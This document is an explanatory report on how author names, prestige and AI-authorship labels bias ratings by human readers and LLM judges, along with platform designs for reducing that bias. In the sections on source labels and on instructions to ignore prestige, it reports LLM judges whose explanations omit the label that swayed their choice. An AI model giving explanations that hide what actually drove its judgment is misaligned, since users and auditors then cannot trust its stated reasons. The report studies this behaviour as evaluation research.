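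Wang and colleagues had two models review 100 papers from ICLR 2025 and varied one sentence in the models' standing instructions. The sentence described the paper as coming from a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution". The table shows how much each description changed the 0-to-10 score on average, compared with using neither.

| Model | "World-leading lab" | "Lesser-known institution" | Gap between the two |
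|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.21 | −0.85 | 1.06 |
| GPT 5.1 | +0.29 | −0.59 | 0.88 |

The unfavourable description lowered the scores of 88% of the papers, including some that the conference had chosen for its most prestigious talks. On average, it lowered a paper's score by almost three times as much as the favourable description raised it. But a model may treat a sentence in its instructions as a hint about how to review, so a real affiliation printed under the title might have less effect.

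In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or two less prestigious public universities in the same states to ten articles from the journal PNAS. They had GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, act first as editor and then as reviewer. They ran every combination of 40 names, four universities and ten papers 50 times for each of five kinds of question. Including some anonymous versions for comparison, they collected 402,500 responses.

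Showing the author's identity lowered the share of reviews that advised rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. The model gave papers from the less prestigious universities quality scores about 1.0% lower when acting as editor and 0.6% lower when acting as reviewer. It also advised rejecting them 0.5 percentage points more often, but this result only just reached statistical significance. On these figures, papers from the less prestigious universities still did better than anonymous ones. In the human experiment with Smith's paper, by contrast, the paper did worse under his junior co-author's name than with no name.

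The 1.7-point drop is less certain than the size of the audit suggests, because only 500 of the 80,500 responses to each question came from anonymous versions. The drop amounts to eight or nine of those 500 reviews, and chance could account for some of it. The comparison between universities uses tens of thousands of responses, but they cover only ten papers. All ten had passed PNAS's review, which means few were close to rejection, and names might matter more for weaker papers.

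The model may have favoured prestigious universities because of what it had learned about academic careers. Howell and colleagues had a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented people. It gave those at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and tenure far more often. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. An LLM judge can therefore start from a mistaken assumption, as a human reader can.

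Only the ICLR results can be compared with human reviewers' ratings on the same scale. When papers had public preprints, the gap in human ratings between the least and most prestigious institutions was 0.06 to 0.19 points wider, while the four AI models' ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points. But the models always saw the description, and hardly any researchers have 100,000 citations. Many human reviewers of papers with preprints probably never learned who wrote them. We can't tell from these figures whether the models or the people were more biased.

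### Which paper to recommend

A search tool has to choose between papers, so a small advantage can decide whether a researcher sees a paper at all. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 research questions in computer science. For each question, the model had to recommend one of ten papers based on each paper's title, abstract, publication venue and citation count, and its authors' names, affiliations and h-indexes.

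The researchers then swapped these details between high-status and low-status papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed 39.2% of their recommendations. The rate was 22% to 27% for the three most advanced models and 63% for Llama 3.1, a small model that anyone can download.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models ran at default settings, where they can give different answers to the same prompt. The kinds of papers the models recommended are better evidence.

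| Original status of the paper | Share of the ten candidates | Recommendations with true details | Recommendations after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Recent work | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

High-status papers got over half of the recommendations when shown with their true author details. After the swap, their share of the recommendations was little more than their share of the candidates. Random variation in the answers wouldn't consistently move recommendations away from the same group.

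Giving middling papers false credentials had much less effect. The models recommended these papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended them slightly less often than chance. The high-status papers kept their real details in this test, so the papers with false credentials still had to compete with them.

The swap also changed details other than the authors' reputations. In a pilot with three small models, the journal or conference mattered most, followed by the authors' h-indexes, while affiliation had almost no effect. This is compatible with the audit with Harvard and Stanford, since a university's name may matter when it is the main clue to an author's standing but add little when the model can also see the author's citation record.

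### Expert, human, LLM, unknown

Some experiments replace the author's name with a general description. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) asked two models to choose the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two short stories. After each pair, the prompt gave a supposed source for each text, such as a human expert. The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the same pair again.

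GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62 of 100 pairs when that answer was labelled "expert" and the second was labelled "unknown source". When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer in 44. The 18-point difference measures the effect of the labels. The table gives this difference for each comparison the researchers reported.

| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
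|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| LLM over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The models preferred texts labelled as expert, then human, then LLM, then unknown. The order is less clear at the bottom, where LLM and unknown differ by only four or five pairs in a hundred. The researchers never compared expert directly with human, but placed expert first because it had a larger advantage over unknown than human did.

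The models also had to give a short reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity or completeness and never mentioned the label, so their explanations gave no sign that it had affected their choices.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six models, found the same preference for human over LLM labels, and at most 2% of explanations mentioned the source. Labels about education had larger effects. Qwen3-235B's choice of story shifted by 74 points depending on which author the prompt called educated. Gender labels made little difference. The average shift across all labels was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points), as we would expect if models rely more on labels when quality is harder to judge.

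The models sometimes mentioned author labels in their explanations. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' education in 76% of its explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 58%. A mention can be a useful warning that the label affected the rating, but the lack of one doesn't show that the label had no effect.

A label can also tell a model that the text is its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose sets of story ingredients from a fixed list, then scored one another's choices. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own choices once the researchers adjusted for each set's quality and each judge's strictness. But the same set scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model", regardless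 of who had actually made the selection.

The effect can depend on which quality the model is rating. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

### A filename that helps one text and hurts another

Popov asked three recent models to rate the writing quality of four short texts from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. He had written the texts himself and never put them online. The file was called "Document", or "Document_from_" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model rated every combination of text and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 ratings.

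None of these names belongs to a famous author, so the experiment tests whether models react to identity cues rather than whether they favour reputation. The models did react, but in different directions. GPT-6.1 Sol gave marks that averaged 0.09 points lower with the AI names than with the neutral filename and "Sergey", and Gemini 4 Argon's averaged 0.20 lower, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's averaged 0.12 higher.

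For some texts, the name changed the score by more than the averages suggest. The first column of results below shows how many more points Gemini gave a file from "Chen" than the same file from "Sergey". The second shows how many more points Claude gave a file labelled with its own name than one labelled with a rival model's.

| Text | Gemini: "Chen" minus "Sergey" | Claude: own name minus rivals' names |
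|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Part of a book | −0.35 | −0.56 |
| Overview of junior chess | +0.01 | −0.49 |
| Exam answer in economics | +0.24 | +0.75 |
| Average | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The name "Chen" lowered the book extract's mark by a third of a point and raised the exam answer's by a quarter of a point. These differences are large for marks that all fell between 2.5 and 6.8, and with 152 repetitions, random variation can't explain them. An auditor who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the names hardly mattered, but another text's gain doesn't help the book extract's author.

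Four texts are too few to show how common such reversals are, so Popov ran a second experiment with 90 texts written by AI models. This time all three models gave files with AI names lower marks on average than files with human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. For GPT and Gemini, a little over 60% of the variation due to labels was the same across texts. For Claude, only about 18% was, so most of the label's effect on its marks depended on the text.

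The effect of a name also depends on how the file reaches the model. The service Popov used to contact the models removed filenames, so he typed the filename into the prompt. In a small extra test with the exam answer, the name "Claude" in the typed filename raised Claude's average mark from 3.56 to 4.25. When the model opened an uploaded file instead, the name lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49. A test of a model in isolation may therefore not predict how it will behave inside a journal's software.

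### Votes between AI agents

On Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents, votes and karma had little to do with what the agents wrote. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days in early 2026 for *Form Without Function*. The correlation between a post's length and its upvotes was only 0.063, and 97.3% of comments got no upvotes. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts. Yet an author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post would get any comments or upvotes. This doesn't show that agents deferred to karma, because karma records past upvotes. Length is also a crude measure of quality. The agents may not have been judging posts much, since the checklist they ran every half hour included commenting but not voting.

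### Removing the name

The simplest remedy is to delete the author's name and affiliation before the text reaches the model. The model then can't respond to the name unless it can work it out some other way. Howell and colleagues point out that software can remove these details reliably and that others can check the removal, whereas hiding authorship from human reviewers is harder because they hear talks and know their colleagues.

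Telling the model to ignore reputation works less well. Jinadu and colleagues tried two such instructions in their test of recommendations. When a mild instruction told models not to consider fame, prestige or citation counts, the share of recommendations that changed after the swap fell from 44.2% to 41.9%, which could be due to chance. Among the three most advanced models, the share rose by about 4 points. A more forceful instruction reduced the overall share to 31.4%.

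The forceful instruction also cut the share of explanations that mentioned prestige from 31.6% to 7.6%, a drop of three-quarters. Changed recommendations fell by less than a third, so a company that checked its tool by reading the explanations would wrongly think it had solved most of the problem.

Deleting the name doesn't help if the model recognises the work. When Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from the ten PNAS articles in their study, GPT-4o-mini could still tell who had written six of them. The model had no internet access and the articles came out after its training data ended, but earlier drafts and news coverage had already linked the titles to the authors. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised them, which a journal can hardly do to a submission it is judging.

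A model that can name a paper's author when asked may not use that information when it scores the paper. If it does, removing names will protect unknown authors less than it seems, because the papers the model recognises have probably already attracted attention. A model that can search the web could identify many more.

The author's name may also remain in the filename, the document's hidden properties, the acknowledgements or a link to the code. Popov suggests scrambling such metadata before the analysis, but notes that an AI system's characteristic phrases and rhythm are harder to remove. A model can also be identified by its choices, even when it wrote none of the text. Chae and colleagues correctly identified, in 51% of cases, which of the ten models had picked a set of story ingredients, compared with 10% by chance.

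Removing names also discards information that might improve the judgment. In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned reputations without regard to who had written the text, so the labels couldn't have made the scores more accurate. On a real platform, an author's record may help a model that can't run code or check a factual claim, just as it may help a human reader. Testing this would require true author records and a measure of quality that doesn't depend on votes or fame.

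## How does saying that an AI wrote a text change its rating?

Labeling a text "AI-written" can lower its rating, much as a famous name can raise it. In experiments that change only the label, the drop among human readers ranges from too small to detect to almost a point on a seven-point scale. In an experiment that gave people and AI models the same task, the label changed the models' ratings more than people's.

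### Queneau or GPT-4?

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. They then asked 556 people to compare five pairs each and choose the passage that better matched the style. One group saw no author labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task. The table shows how often each chose GPT-4's version.

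| Evaluators | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The 13.7-point difference overstates the effect a site would see if it began labelling AI text honestly, because it compares a true label with a false one. GPT-4's versions scored 7.5 points lower with true labels than with no labels, which turned a small lead over Queneau into a rough tie.

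The published margins of error treat each person's five choices as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. But the 13.7-point shift is still unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each person's five choices had been perfectly correlated, leaving only 556 independent answers, the shift would be about 2.6 standard errors from zero.

The word "AI" may not have caused the whole shift. The human label named Queneau and his translator, so some people may have deferred to a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a shift about as large, but they ran that check only on AI models. The participants also judged how well a passage fitted a style rather than how good it was.

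All 13 models shifted more than the people did as a group. When Haverals and Martin had 14 models compare Queneau's versions with versions by all 14 models, the shift was 25.8 points, and swapping the labels reversed the choice in about a third of cases. The models' explanations changed too. One praised the translator's Cockney spelling for its "deep commitment" to the accent when the passage was correctly labelled, while another called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labelled as AI-written. These models were available in the first half of 2025. The three newer models that Popov tested also gave lower ratings on average to files with AI names, but only by about a tenth of a point out of ten.

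One of the styles bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. The models still chose it 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written, compared with 29% when it was correctly labeled as AI-written. People chose it less often under the human label (18%) than under the AI label (39%), but with just over 30 people in each group, that difference could be chance. Readers can check this rule by looking for the letter, so the label should hardly have mattered. The models apparently didn't check carefully, since some praised the passage for avoiding the letter.

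### Poems, short stories and a news article

A famous name may also explain part of the largest drop in human readers' ratings. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 466 people rated ten poems. Some participants were told that named poets had written the poems, and others were told that an AI program had written them. The same poem was rated 0.81 points out of 7 higher with a poet's name than with the AI label.

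The drop was much smaller when the human author was someone readers had never heard of. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), each participant read one of two 200-word stories, both written by the AI model Claude. The story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or shown with no author line. The average ratings across creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend were 4.72 out of 7 for Taylor, 4.52 for Claude and 4.37 with no author line. None of these differences was statistically significant.

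The experiment had only 254 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The published averages imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.6 points for Taylor's advantage over Claude. That range is consistent with a modest AI penalty or none, but not with one as large as in the poetry experiment.

The average also hid a difference between readers. People with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story under Taylor's name than under Claude's, while people with a high opinion of AI showed no such preference. A label's effect on a site's scores will therefore depend on who votes there and whether they notice the label. In this study, 43 of the 300 people recruited couldn't correctly recall the author information minutes after seeing it. The researchers excluded them, so the result covers only readers who remembered it.

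For factual writing, the best sample comes from Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. They showed an article about universal basic income, styled like a BBC News page, to 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses through a standing survey panel. For about half, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

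| Outcome | Effect of the label | Scale | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | −0.163 | 5 points | below 0.001 |
| Interest in the policy | −0.096 | 4 points | below 0.01 |
| Support for the policy | −0.022 | 5 points | 0.616 |
| Concern about online misinformation | −0.014 | 5 points | 0.742 |

The label made people trust the article slightly less and slightly less interested in learning about the policy, but it didn't detectably change their view of the policy or of online news in general. Perceived accuracy fell by about 4% of the scale, which is similar to the effect of an ordinary author's name in peer review and far smaller than the effect of Vernon Smith's name.

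The effect may also be fading as people become more familiar with generative AI. Half of the participants read a short introduction to generative AI before they read the article. The results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among those who hadn't read the introduction and about 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and this was one of about a dozen interactions they tested, so the finding needs to be replicated. But they ran the survey in mid-2024, when many participants had heard little about generative AI, and far more people use it now.

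### Effort, accuracy and trust

Readers may rate AI text lower because they think it took less work. Todasco and Cesare asked participants how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes under Taylor's name, 75 when no author was named and 6 under Claude's. People who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more.

Enjoyment may affect the estimate rather than the other way around, since someone who likes a story may assume that it took a long time to write. If perceived effort mattered much, ratings should have dropped visibly when the estimate fell 23-fold, and they didn't. For one of the stories, the researchers' own model implies that the AI label lowered enjoyment by a full point through perceived effort and raised it by slightly more in some other way. A simpler reading is that perceived effort had little influence on enjoyment.

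For news and technical answers, a more convincing explanation is that readers expect text labeled as AI-written to be less accurate. That expectation may be sensible when they can't check the facts, but the same label covers a free chatbot's answer from 2023, an answer from a current model that has run the code it recommends, and a draft that an expert has corrected line by line. Readers who formed their expectations from early chatbots will underestimate the accuracy of much of what they read now.

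Disclosing AI use can also lower trust in the person who discloses it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with over 3,000 participants in which this happened because people saw the work as less legitimate. Trust fell whether or not they already suspected AI use. An author who uses AI can therefore expect to keep more trust by not disclosing it, unless somebody finds out.

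### The case for hiding AI authorship and the case for disclosing it

Hiding authorship leads readers to judge an AI's text as they would a person's. If two answers contain the same working code, a programmer who needs the code has no reason to prefer the human one. By the equal-treatment standard, a label that lowers one answer's score introduces bias.

But readers also have interests besides a fair score. They may feel deceived if they believed a text described someone's own experience and later learn that an AI invented it. They may also want to know who is responsible for any mistakes. An AI model can't lose its reputation on the site or come back to fix an error, so readers need to know whether a person has checked the text and takes responsibility for it.

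Authorship matters more when votes also build reputation, because a member who pastes in AI answers earns points for the tool's ability. Later readers will expect too much of what that member writes without AI.

Hiding the label doesn't stop readers from guessing. In the poetry experiment, another 230 people received no information about the authors. They attributed 45% of the human poets' work to an AI, but only 39% of the AI's work. They also rated a poem 0.89 points higher when they believed that a person had written it. Part of that gap probably arose because people assumed that a person had written the poems they liked. Even so, unlabelled human authors can get lower ratings because readers wrongly suspect them of using AI, and a reliable label would protect them.

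Labels are reliable only if authors are honest. Dibia cites a study of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon, in which none of the books with substantial detected AI text carried a disclosure. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which warnings on some items made the items without warnings more believable. If only honest authors label their AI text, dishonest ones may avoid the penalty and also gain credibility.

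Stack Overflow instead banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, saying that they looked plausible but were too often wrong, and later extended the ban to other generative AI tools. A ban removes the need for a label only if moderators can recognise AI text. In six experiments that Dibia cites, people trying to identify AI-written personal profiles were right 50% to 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. People who use AI for writing every day do much better, so experienced moderators may too.

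### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and two of its duties concern written text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The marks don't have to be visible to readers, and source code is exempt.

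The other duty falls on "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. They must visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The duty doesn't apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it. A spelling check isn't enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

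The EU amended the Act shortly before these duties began, but left the labelling duty for text unchanged. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced only paragraph 7 of Article 50, on voluntary codes of practice. A separate provision gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

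Most posts on a discussion site probably fall outside the labelling duty. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist who posts an AI-written answer has no duty to label it. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts could count as a deployer, but the text must also concern a matter of public interest, which a post about vaccine safety might do but an answer about a database fault is unlikely to. Upvotes are unlikely to count as human review, because the Commission requires reviewers with relevant knowledge to examine the substance. It gives academic peer review as an example.

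### Showing the label after the vote

A site could hide the label until a reader has voted. The label then couldn't affect the vote, provided readers can't change their votes afterwards. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated images without knowing who had made them, then gave the same images lower ratings after learning that an AI had. If readers could change their votes, much of the penalty for AI authorship would probably return.

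This would keep the disclosure from affecting the score. It might also make authors more honest, since admitting to AI use would no longer lose them votes on that post. Readers could still trust their later posts less, so authors would have less reason to hide their AI use, but still some.

Someone who came only to copy a piece of code may never vote, but needs to know before using it whether a person has checked it. The site would have to let such readers see the label without voting, and then bar them from voting on that post. Early voters could also reveal the label in the comments. And when voters can't judge accuracy themselves, hiding the label removes a clue that might have helped them.

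If a text falls under the EU's labelling duty, labelling it after the vote is too late. Paragraph 5 of Article 50, as reprinted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires disclosure "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure", and voters have already read the text by the time they vote. But the duty covers published text, so on that wording a journal or conference can withhold the label from reviewers while a manuscript is confidential and print it with the accepted paper.

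## What can a platform do between showing names and hiding them?

A platform can hide names from some readers or for part of the time, or show the names and hide the points. It can also show everything and adjust the votes afterwards. Journals and social networks already use some of these designs, but researchers have tested only a few in experiments.

### Vote first, see the name afterwards

A platform can hide an author's name until a reader has voted on the text, then show it, so authors keep public credit for their work. Dev and colleagues suggest that sites might also hide reputation, vote totals and similar signals until people have voted, though they say the effects need more research.

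Few reviewers at ITCS 2023 changed their scores after seeing the authors' names. Website voters may change theirs more readily, because clicking an arrow takes less effort than reviewing a paper, so a website should probably lock each vote before it reveals the author's name.

Some people may vote carelessly just to see the name. Dev and colleagues cite research by Glenski and colleagues, who found that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on. Letting readers see the name without voting, as with AI labels, would remove this reason to vote carelessly.

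In a conversation, if a reader votes on Vera's answer and then sees her name, her reply further down the page is no longer anonymous. The site could hide every name on the page until the reader has finished voting, labeling the authors "A" and "B" so that the reader can tell who is answering whom.

### Hide names from a few readers at random

A site could hide each post's author from a small random sample of readers, show names to everyone else, and use the sample's votes to rank posts. This would make the experiment on the Reddit-like site permanent. According to MIT Sloan, Taylor and colleagues simulated a ranking that included votes on anonymised posts and found that it can improve content quality. The result depends on how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. Chand and colleagues reran the experiment's regressions in their reanalysis, but not the simulation.

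An invented example shows what the design can do and how many readers it needs. Suppose 12% of readers would upvote Tom's comment on its merits and 10% would upvote Vera's. Vera's name adds 3 percentage points, so 13% of the readers who see it upvote her comment. Tom's name adds nothing. The site hides both names from 5% of readers. The table gives the approximate chance that Tom's comment, the better of the two, ranks first if a coin toss settles ties.

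| Views of each comment | Ranked by the 5% who see no names | Ranked by everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 18% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 0.2% |

More votes from readers who see the names make the wrong order more certain. The 5% sample gets the order right more often as it grows, but it grows slowly. At 200 views it contains ten people, whose votes get the order right only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Comments in the real experiment had about 36 viewers each, so a 5% sample would have been about two people.

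The design therefore works best for posts with large audiences, unless the site hides names from a larger share of readers. Hiding them from half of the readers would give Tom his 92% chance after 2,000 views instead of 20,000. A site could start with a large share for each new post and reduce it as votes come in.

If a site hides the author's name from a 5% sample of each post's readers, any one reader misses the name on only one post in 20, on average. But the site must also hide the vote total from the sample, so that earlier votes don't influence theirs.

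### Use reputation without printing it on the post

A platform can keep a record of each author's past work, hide it from voters, and use it to decide what the author may do or how prominently their posts appear. Community Notes on X comes close to this. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to other people's posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different points of view find it helpful.

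Twitter (now X) gave these volunteers aliases in 2021, when the programme was called Birdwatch. According to Engadget's *Twitter adds aliases to protect contributors to its Birdwatch fact check program* (2021), the company hoped that aliases would make people focus on the note rather than its writer, and feel more comfortable criticising their own political side. To keep writers accountable, it also added profile pages listing each alias's past contributions. Raters can therefore still look up a writer's record, but they have to go to another page.

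On Birdwatch, volunteers must earn the right to write notes. According to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes*, new volunteers start with a Rating Impact score of zero and raise it by reliably identifying which of other people's notes are helpful. They can write their own notes once they reach five points. Those who repeatedly write unhelpful notes lose points and may be temporarily barred from writing more.

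The company later extended the rule to existing volunteers because, according to a statement in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, it had greatly increased the average quality of notes. That is the platform's own before-and-after comparison. Notes may have improved because rating notes taught people what a good one looks like, or because the rule kept out people who weren't keen enough to rate notes first.

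The scoring also brings back the conformity problem, although volunteers are guessing the verdict on a note rather than on a famous author. A rating counts in a volunteer's favour when it matches the note's eventual status, so someone who wants to reach five points quickly should rate notes as they expect others to.

A writer's record can still affect who gets attention when it is hidden from raters. X considers a writer's past success when it chooses which proposed notes to show raters. A newcomer's note can therefore fail because too few people rate it, even though no rater knows the writer is new.

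Meta's *Community Notes* on Facebook, Instagram and Threads show no author names, not even aliases. Meta says it may later give contributors profiles with a display name and a record of their work.

Anonymity doesn't protect notes from organised voting, because people can campaign against a note without knowing who wrote it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes how the X account Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note lost its "helpful" status about a day later, though the campaign may not have been the cause. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least 20 other such appeals by this Telegram channel and another one.

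A platform that grants privileges based on reputation also has to decide how much newcomers may do. Stack Overflow's "free votes", which let people vote before they have enough points, began as an experiment to teach new users how voting works. Stack Overflow believes they are one of the best ways to get newcomers to return. They also widen the range of voters, but anyone who opens many accounts gets some free votes with each.

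A platform that hides authors' names can also let reputation affect a post's rank directly, by adding the author's record to the score as one extra vote, as in the earlier calculation. Community Notes isn't a test of this, because it uses writers' records to decide who can write and which notes raters see.

### Show the name but hide the points

On a large site, most readers don't recognise most names, so they may learn more from a score of 40,000 than from the name "Vera". Moving points and badges to a profile page while keeping names on posts would keep conversations easy to follow and authors publicly responsible for what they write. Votes would also depend less on a score that reflects persistence as well as skill.

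Hiding badges and points would do little about authors whom readers already know. Vernon Smith's name changed reviewers' verdicts without any badge, and Quora users complained that popular people got upvotes for poor answers even without a points system.

Dev and colleagues concluded, on uncertain evidence, that badges influence voters more than points do. If that's right, a site should hide the badges first. But readers may ignore badges they don't understand, as in *Virtual lab coats*. A site could find out by showing all readers the author's name and hiding the points from a random half of them.

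### Correct the votes afterwards

A site could instead leave the page as it is and subtract the votes that the author's reputation probably brought in. Dev and colleagues propose their estimates for this purpose. Suppose an answer on Math has a score of 12 and its author has nine gold badges. With the coefficient of 0.179, the corrected score is:

(12 + 1) ÷ 10^0.179 − 1 ≈ 7.6

The coefficient of 0.113 from the ordinary regression gives 9.0 instead. If a competing answer by someone with no gold badges has a score of 8, which answer comes first depends on the coefficient used. On English, where a gold badge had about twice the effect, the same answer would drop to about 4.7. Each community therefore needs its own correction, and an error in the estimate can put the worse answer on top.

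Besides reputation, a platform has to correct for an answer's initial position and its first few votes. Dev and colleagues estimate that ordinary regression understates the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overstates the effect of the early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The two effects are hard to separate because the site orders answers by votes.

A site could avoid these statistical problems by hiding names from a random sample of readers and comparing their votes with those of readers who saw the names, but it would need a great many votes. The experiment by Taylor and colleagues estimated even the average effect only roughly, and its roughly 3,400 observations per commenter were too few to calculate a separate correction for each person. The site would have to apply an average correction to everyone with a similar reputation, including authors whose readers had ignored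 their reputation.

Well-regarded authors may also resent losing votes that people cast for them. If the correction is large enough, some may post their best work from a new account.

### Set aside some attention for newcomers

None of these designs helps a post that nobody opens. Dev and colleagues cite a study by Gilbert, who found that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. The links were the same both times, so good material can fail just because too few people notice it.

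A site could reserve one place in ten on its front page for posts by new members. If 10,000 people visit in a day and see ten posts each, the reserved place provides 10,000 views. If the site divides those views evenly among 200 posts by new members, each post gets 50.

Suppose 10% of readers upvote a good post and 5% upvote a mediocre one, and the site shows each new post to 50 readers and promotes those that get at least five upvotes. It will promote 57% of the good posts and 10% of the mediocre ones. If only 20 of 200 new posts are good, the site will promote about 11 good posts and 19 mediocre ones. To do better, it would need more views per post or a second round of testing.

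This fills a tenth of each reader's front page with items that will often be weaker than the ones they replaced. It also helps spammers, since every new account gets a guaranteed audience.

Some experimental evidence suggests that early recognition keeps newcomers active. When Wachs and colleagues added an upvote to people's questions on Stack Overflow, those people became more likely to post again. But the researchers gave votes rather than views, and a newcomer who gets 50 views and no upvotes may be more discouraged than one nobody noticed.

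### Let authors choose

A platform can let authors decide whether to show their names. Those who expect unfair treatment can hide their names, and those who want credit can sign their work, but readers may draw conclusions from the choice.

Suppose there are five authors, and readers who see their names expect their work to deserve ratings of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. Readers who see no name expect the average for the authors who are still anonymous.

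| Still anonymous | What readers expect when they see no name | Who gains by revealing their name |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 7 | 9 and 8 |
| 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 6, 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | nobody |

At first, anonymity hurts only the two best-known authors. Once they reveal their names, a missing name looks worse, so the next author reveals theirs too. In the end only the author with the lowest standing is anonymous, and readers expect a 5, just as they would if they saw the name. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023) call this the full-disclosure principle in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*. It also explains why politicians publish their tax records when they don't have to.

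The argument assumes that authors know their standing and act on it, and that readers work out what a missing name implies. If some well-known authors hide their names regardless, the process stops early. If the five authors were instead five equally large groups, and a fifth of each group always stayed anonymous, readers would expect about 6.1 when they saw no name. Everyone in the two lowest groups would do at least slightly better by staying anonymous, and the lowest group would gain more than a point.

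Early results from journals looked discouraging. From 2015 to 2017, 25 *Nature* journals let authors choose between single-blind and double-blind review. *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model* (2018) reports that 12% of authors chose double-blind review and that their papers did worse. According to Smirnova and colleagues, 4% of authors at the most prestigious institutions chose it, compared with 8% at middling ones and 13% at the least prestigious. They also report that the journals eventually accepted 25% of double-blind papers and 44% of single-blind ones.

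IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics, saw a similar gap in a pilot. According to Physics Today's *Physicists cozy up to double blind peer review*, authors chose double-blind review for about 20% of papers, and the journals rejected 70% of those, compared with 50% of the rest. The papers may have been weaker, or reviewers may have been more objective without names. Reviewers may also have assumed that authors who hid their names produced worse work, as the unravelling argument predicts.

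The *Nature* results suggest that reviewers' suspicions aren't the whole explanation. Double-blind papers also did worse at the first decision, before review, when editors normally know who the authors are. Either these papers were weaker on average or the editors held the choice of double-blind review against them.

### What happened when a publisher encouraged anonymity

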